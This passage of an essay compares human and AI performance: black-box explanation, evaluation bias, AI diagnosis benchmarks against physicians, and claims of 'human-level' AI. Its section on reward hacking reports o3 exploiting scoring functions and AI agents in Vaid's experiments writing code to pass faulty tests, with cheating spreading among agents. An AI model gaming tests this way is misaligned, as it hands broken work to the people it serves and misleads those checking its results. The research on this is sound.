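Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some networks may be "proper black boxes", whose decisions depend on combinations of pixel values that match no ordinary concept. Any explanation of these networks in terms of beliefs and reasons would be an approximation that nobody could check. Günther and Kasirzadeh would explain them by their design instead, but a list of layers and connections doesn't show why a network classified a particular photograph as a dog. The Boeing system, by contrast, was conventional software with a fault that engineers could describe in a sentence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, they could look inside the model and run experiments on it that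 would be impossible on a person, which is a reason to ask for fuller explanations.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but disputes what follows from that. He argues that hidden human processes are stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, because they evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data with different goals. For example, a hidden process in a person may produce familiar kinds of racism, while one in a machine may produce new kinds that nobody knows to look for. Hill overstates how safe human decision-making is, but people do have long experience of how other people go wrong. His argument is strongest for new systems and weakens as a system builds up a record.

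The Psychologist reported on a research team that argued it may harm society to hold accurate but inscrutable algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people. The magazine's writer noted that this argument depends on evidence that the algorithms really are more accurate.

None of this contradicts Buckner, who allows that there may be "good reasons to demand more" of networks than of people. For example, a regulator can require more transparency from a machine than from a judge without believing that judges are transparent.

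### Chasing the score

The complaint about reward hacking concerns networks trained by reinforcement learning. Such a network tries actions, receives a score from a rule its programmers wrote, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that score well. OpenAI researchers trained one to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward. It learned to turn in tight circles and collect bonus items that kept reappearing, and it never finished the race. Another network, trained to move a simulated two-legged animal forward in Half-Cheetah, learned to fall over and flop along on its back. Critics say such networks lack common sense and learn to raise the score without understanding the problem.

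Buckner replies that people exploit rewards too. In the video game Fallout 4, players gain a little experience by building things, and some spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player until they had filled an abandoned town. Students chase grades, and academics chase the h-index, a number based on how often others cite their papers. Institutions introduced these measures to track learning and good research, but people can raise them without learning much or doing much good research.

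A critic might answer that the Fallout players know that statues aren't the point. Buckner partly agrees, since he says nobody concludes that the players have misunderstood the game. But the players know about the other goals and choose the points anyway, while the CoastRunners network was trained only on the score. It was never told to win the race, so it didn't misunderstand its task either. The comparison shows that both people and networks will pursue a badly chosen score, but not that they do it for the same reasons.

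Language models are a better test because developers can tell them in words what they want. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 still exploited scoring rules. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it eventually did so in every run. It did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another set of tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may have prompted o3 to exploit it and made that easier. METR also mentions other possible causes, such as harder tasks. It saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

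Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, went further by explicitly forbidding the exploit. In 17 experiments, 20,111 AI agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Some agents instead wrote code designed to get past the faulty test, and how many did so depended heavily on what they had been told and shown.

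| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, with only honest work on record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| In a team, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |

These agents were more like the Fallout players than the boat, because they broke a rule stated in their instructions. In their written reasoning, they often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat. That reasoning may not be accurate, but the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat also suggest that agents treated acceptance as permission. The teammate's code may also have shown them a method that worked.

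Vaid compares this with psychological research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing signs that others have done so. The resemblance supports Buckner, but Vaid didn't test people. The examples of grades and statues don't show how often people or models would cheat. To find out whether people are as prone to this as models, researchers would have to give both the same faulty test, the same rule and a comparable reason to want to pass.

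Even if networks exploited rewards only as often as people do, the behaviour could still do harm. Buckner calls reward hacking a pathology and blames it for damage well beyond video games. A player who builds statues all day mostly wastes his own time, but an agent that games a software test may leave its employer with broken code. Other agents may also copy the cheating. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The spread was not inevitable, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

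Buckner suggests repairing the environment, just as game designers respond to an exploit by changing the game rather than lecturing players. He also suggests giving networks a wider range of signals, comparable to fatigue, pain or embarrassment, because people evolved many checks on any single reward. Vaid's results give this some support. Adding a note that admitted the test was faulty cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%. But the note only cut copying by GPT-5.6 Luna from 95% to 81%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, without a better environment. The agent's own training probably matters too, so Buckner goes too far when he suggests improving the environment "rather than" faulting the agent. But Claude's good record may not carry over to other tasks. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied its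 teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

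## How fair comparison changes verdicts on AI milestones and failures

Buckner ends his paper by asking researchers to think more explicitly about how they align human and machine performance. His argument suggests four things to check in any comparison: which people took part, what conditions each side worked under, how the researchers scored the answers, and what the comparison was for.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (journal version March 2026), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf extend the argument to language models, which Buckner had set aside. Psychologists who study people recognize that performance can overstate or understate competence, since a student may pass by cheating or fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models mostly use this distinction to explain away good results rather than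 bad ones.

### Failures caused by the test

Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. This assumption ignores auxiliary factors, which are influences outside that ability that can make a competent system fail. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds.

- **Extra demands of the task.** Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers simply compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it.
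- **Too little computation.** Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can process a sentence for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In one example, someone had to buy larger jars because something was too big to fit. After a few rounds, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more rounds, it correctly favoured the glow sticks that were supposed to go inside.
- **Interference.** A small network trained on a type of addition can learn a general method while it still holds memorised answers from its training. Those answers spoil its results on new sums until further training removes them.

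Animal researchers have made the same mistake. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe experiments in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward. The experimenters had used a container to move the reward behind a screen, and the dogs were following the container. Other tests now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

The clearest example involving language models is a test of nested grammar. In "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "man" is closer to it. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) used harder sentences of this sort, with clauses inside other clauses, and found that people outperformed language models. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the sentences with no introduction to the task. Lampinen (2023) put a few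 worked examples in the models' prompts to make up for this, and the models then did as well as people or better. They also handled deeper nesting, for which there is no human baseline.

The examples may have taught the models the answer, but the people also had practice and feedback, so the same doubt would apply to their scores.

### When the excuse fails

If a defender of AI can always blame some auxiliary factor, no failure will ever count against a model. To avoid this, researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure goes away, as it did when Lampinen's explanation was tested.

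Another dispute, over reasoning by analogy, is less settled. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles that require applying a change made in one string of letters to another string. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet in front of them. The excuse is reasonable because researchers can test it by giving a model the tool.

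The image generators of the early 2020s had failures that fair comparison does not excuse. Buckner's 2021 paper left open whether networks could combine familiar ideas into new ones. His later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, treats these generators as perhaps the most impressive artificial systems yet at doing so. In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a set of comments on the book for a 2024 meeting, the philosopher Weiskopf collects evidence that the generators often could not combine ideas in this way.

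Conwell and Ullman (2023) had DALL-E 2 draw 1,350 pictures of objects and characters in simple relations, such as one thing on another or one character helping another. Human judges found that the pictures matched their descriptions 22.2% of the time. A few relations, including touching and kicking, reached about 40%, but even those scores may have depended on familiar scenes, since the system could draw a child touching a bowl more easily than a monkey touching an iguana.

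Many image generators relied on CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a piece of text. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues tested it on coloured shapes. CLIP was right more than 92% of the time on descriptions such as "red cube". It scored much lower on descriptions such as "cube behind cylinder", with 26.8% on the training examples and 0% on examples that tested whether it could generalise.

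Zhang and Lewis (2023) removed two possible causes of CLIP's failures, cluttered photographs and a lack of suitable practice, by training it in a world with only a sphere, a cylinder and a cube, and four relations between them. After 10,000 labelled pictures, it still scored 0% on generalisation. Extra training raised its score on its practice pictures but not on generalisation. When the researchers replaced the part that reads the text and trained the network further, it became perfect on the practice pictures but still failed on all the others.

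Some other obstacle could still be responsible for the failure, but anyone who proposes one now has to show that removing it improves the networks' performance. Until then, the sensible conclusion is that these networks had not learned the relations.

That conclusion covers systems from 2024 and earlier, so it doesn't show how well current generators draw a cube behind a cylinder. Weiskopf concludes more broadly that no known version of this type of network looks likely to explain human imagination. He mentions research suggesting that different training data makes such networks more like people, but replies that the data should also resemble what a person experiences. This is a fair requirement for a model of the human mind, though not for a commercial image generator.

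### Right answers by unfamiliar methods

The second bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", affects how people interpret a model's successes. It is the assumption that a model has no general solution if it matches human performance by a different method. They compare a program that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general way to add. Only the second can add new numbers, and it is competent even if no person adds that way.

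Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses an unfamiliar two-pathway method to add 36 and 59. By this standard, the strangeness of the method doesn't count against Claude, but a failure on longer or less familiar numbers would. Even that failure might have another cause. Voudouris and colleagues point out that language models read common numbers such as 100 as single units, which makes long sums awkward, and that models do much better when researchers reduce this problem.

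This bias concerns the process behind a performance, which is why Millière and Rathkopf distinguish it from anthropofabulation. Both biases can lead evaluators to set a standard that only a person could meet.

Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that human thought may be the only sensible yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They agree that researchers have to start there, but they want human abilities to guide the search without becoming requirements. A definition of reasoning that requires brain tissue, for example, would rule out computers without any experiment.

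This works for deciding whether a model has an ability, but less well for Buckner's purpose of modelling human thought, where the method matters. An unfamiliar method also deserves extra testing, since it may fail where nobody would expect a person to, as with the altered panda.

### A test that was unfair to doctors

Fair comparison can also shrink an AI system's apparent lead over people. The standard warning from animal research is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues, which the audience had overlooked. An AI system's lead may likewise come partly from how the researchers treated the human participants.

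In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Each case begins with a few sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system asks questions and orders tests, a separate language model supplies the results from the case file, and the doctor or system eventually commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, challenging them and controlling costs.

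Microsoft's AI diagnostic tool, using OpenAI's o3 model, was right in 79.9% of cases at a low-cost setting and 85.5% at its most accurate setting. Twenty-one physicians averaged 19.9%. Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, reported that the tool was four times more accurate than doctors.

But Microsoft had told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The researchers acknowledged that doctors normally look things up, consult colleagues and refer hard cases to specialists. A language model doesn't need to look up much of what doctors look up, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text.

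The version that *Science* published in October 2026 includes physicians who could use textbooks and web searches. The Korean report 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives results for physicians with and without these resources. It also gives the same number of journal cases as the 2025 study, so the two versions probably use the same cases.

| Result | 2025 version | 2026 version |
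|---|---|---|
| AI system, journal cases | 79.9% to 85.5% | 83% |
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with references | Not tested | 36% |
| Emergency cases, AI and physicians | Not tested | 80% and 47% |

Reference materials therefore reduced the gap from 61 percentage points to 47. The reported advantage shrank too. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The AI was no worse than before, but the doctors had been working under a handicap, and removing it closed about a quarter of the gap. The most obvious explanation for the rest is that the system is much better than a lone generalist at these cases.

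The choice of doctors still matters. All 21 in the 2025 study were generalists, and the 2026 comparison also left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases. Each doctor worked alone against a system that simulates a panel. The lead doesn't depend on the panel, though, because o3 scored 78.6% without it. Nori and colleagues ask whether they should compare such a system with one doctor or with a whole hospital team, which would be a harder test.

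The AI systems might also have succeeded by memorising answers, a Clever Hans problem. In 2025, the researchers held back the 56 newest cases for a final test, most of them published after the models' training data ended. The systems did slightly better on these than on the full set, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. This check is weaker for newer models. According to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), the best 2026 results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which may have learned from articles that o3 had never seen. Memorisation is less likely in the emergency cases, which came from hospital admissions, and the system still led by 33 points on those.

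### What the score leaves out

In the 2025 study, o3 also marked the answers, including those from the system built on it. It counted a diagnosis as correct if treatment would stay largely the same. Doctors checked 112 of its marks and disagreed with five. In four of those, they thought o3 had wrongly rejected a correct diagnosis. Biased marking is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

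Changing the scoring method can change the result much more. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues, who scored several stages of clinical reasoning separately. Models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Scoring only the final diagnosis would hide this weakness, which matters a great deal to a doctor who relies on a model early in a case, when little is known.

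Microsoft's journal cases also included no healthy patients, so the 2025 test couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose healthy people with a disease. The later simulation did not establish what would happen to patients either, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. That study matters more than another test against physicians for a hospital deciding whether to use the system.

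### "Real" learning

Some disputes about AI, like the one about theory of mind in chimpanzees, persist after everyone accepts the scores. Buckner is suspicious when critics say that a machine lacks "genuine" or "real" intelligence or learning. He calls such adjectives "baldly honorific", since critics can change the standard whenever a machine meets the old one.

Buckner's example is a 2018 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues, who denied that deep networks really learn. Buckner reports that, by their standard, real learners can demonstrate what they have learned by appealing to formal definitions of the key terms, as a mathematics student does when proving a theorem. By this standard, children don't really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects. He concludes that these critics care about one special type of learning, which is less central to human thought than they suppose.

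AI systems have since become able to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. To do this, they must define their terms exactly and justify every step from those definitions, so in mathematics they appear to meet the requirement Buckner describes. But it would be odd to conclude that they really learn while a toddler does not. Proving a theorem doesn't demonstrate the other things a network has learned, such as how to recognise a dog, and a defender of the standard could object on those grounds. But people can't formally demonstrate how they recognise dogs either.

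Buckner also has practical objections. Early AI researchers often began with peak human achievements and coded the knowledge by hand, and their programs tended to fail outside narrow tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but would have needed complete reprogramming to play another game. A strict definition can also obscure how people reason. Experiments suggest that even mathematics students rely more on perception and pattern-matching than the idea of mathematics as formal proof implies.

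Still, Bringsjord and colleagues deserve some credit for stating a standard that a machine could meet. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) discusses critics who often don't. These critics dismiss language models as "just next-token predictors", meaning programs that only predict the next piece of text, without saying which ability is missing. Hussain and colleagues reply that one could equally call people "next-child producers", since evolution selected them for reproduction, but a simple goal can produce a complicated system. They ask critics to use the same standards for models and people. The comparison doesn't show that language models think, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that it does.

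Raising a standard is sometimes justified. After someone discovers how Clever Hans got his answers, it is reasonable to repeat the test without his owner in view. The critic should explain how the system could have passed without the ability being tested, and should be willing to give people the revised test too. Without such an explanation, a new requirement looks like an attempt to protect the old conclusion.

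### Which humans "human-level" refers to

The same problem affects claims about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which people often describe as AI with human-level ability across many kinds of tasks. "Human-level" could mean the level of a typical person, a typical professional or the best person in each field. The distinction between these standards resembles Buckner's distinction between "ms+" and "ms++".

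In Microsoft's 2025 study, AI outscored both the average physician and the best one. The best physician scored 41%, about twice the average, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without the simulated panel, scored 49.3%. A comparison with a team of specialists might give a different result, as might one with ordinary adults, who would presumably diagnose almost none of these cases. The term "human-level diagnosis" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which humans the AI is being compared with.

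Fair comparison is harder for general intelligence because nobody is an expert at everything. Nori and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of their cases, and medicine is only one field. No person could match the best specialist in every field, so by Hume's Dictum, requiring this of an AI system is too strict a test of whether it has general intelligence at all.

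It may be the right test for other purposes. An employer who wants to replace a specialist, for example, needs to know how the system compares with specialists. The title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also implies a comparison with more than a single generalist. A typical-human standard has a weakness too, because an average can hide very uneven performance. A system could beat most doctors at diagnosis and still fail a spatial task that a child finds easy. Whether to call it human-level would then depend on how much weight each task gets, and we can't determine those weights from the test scores.
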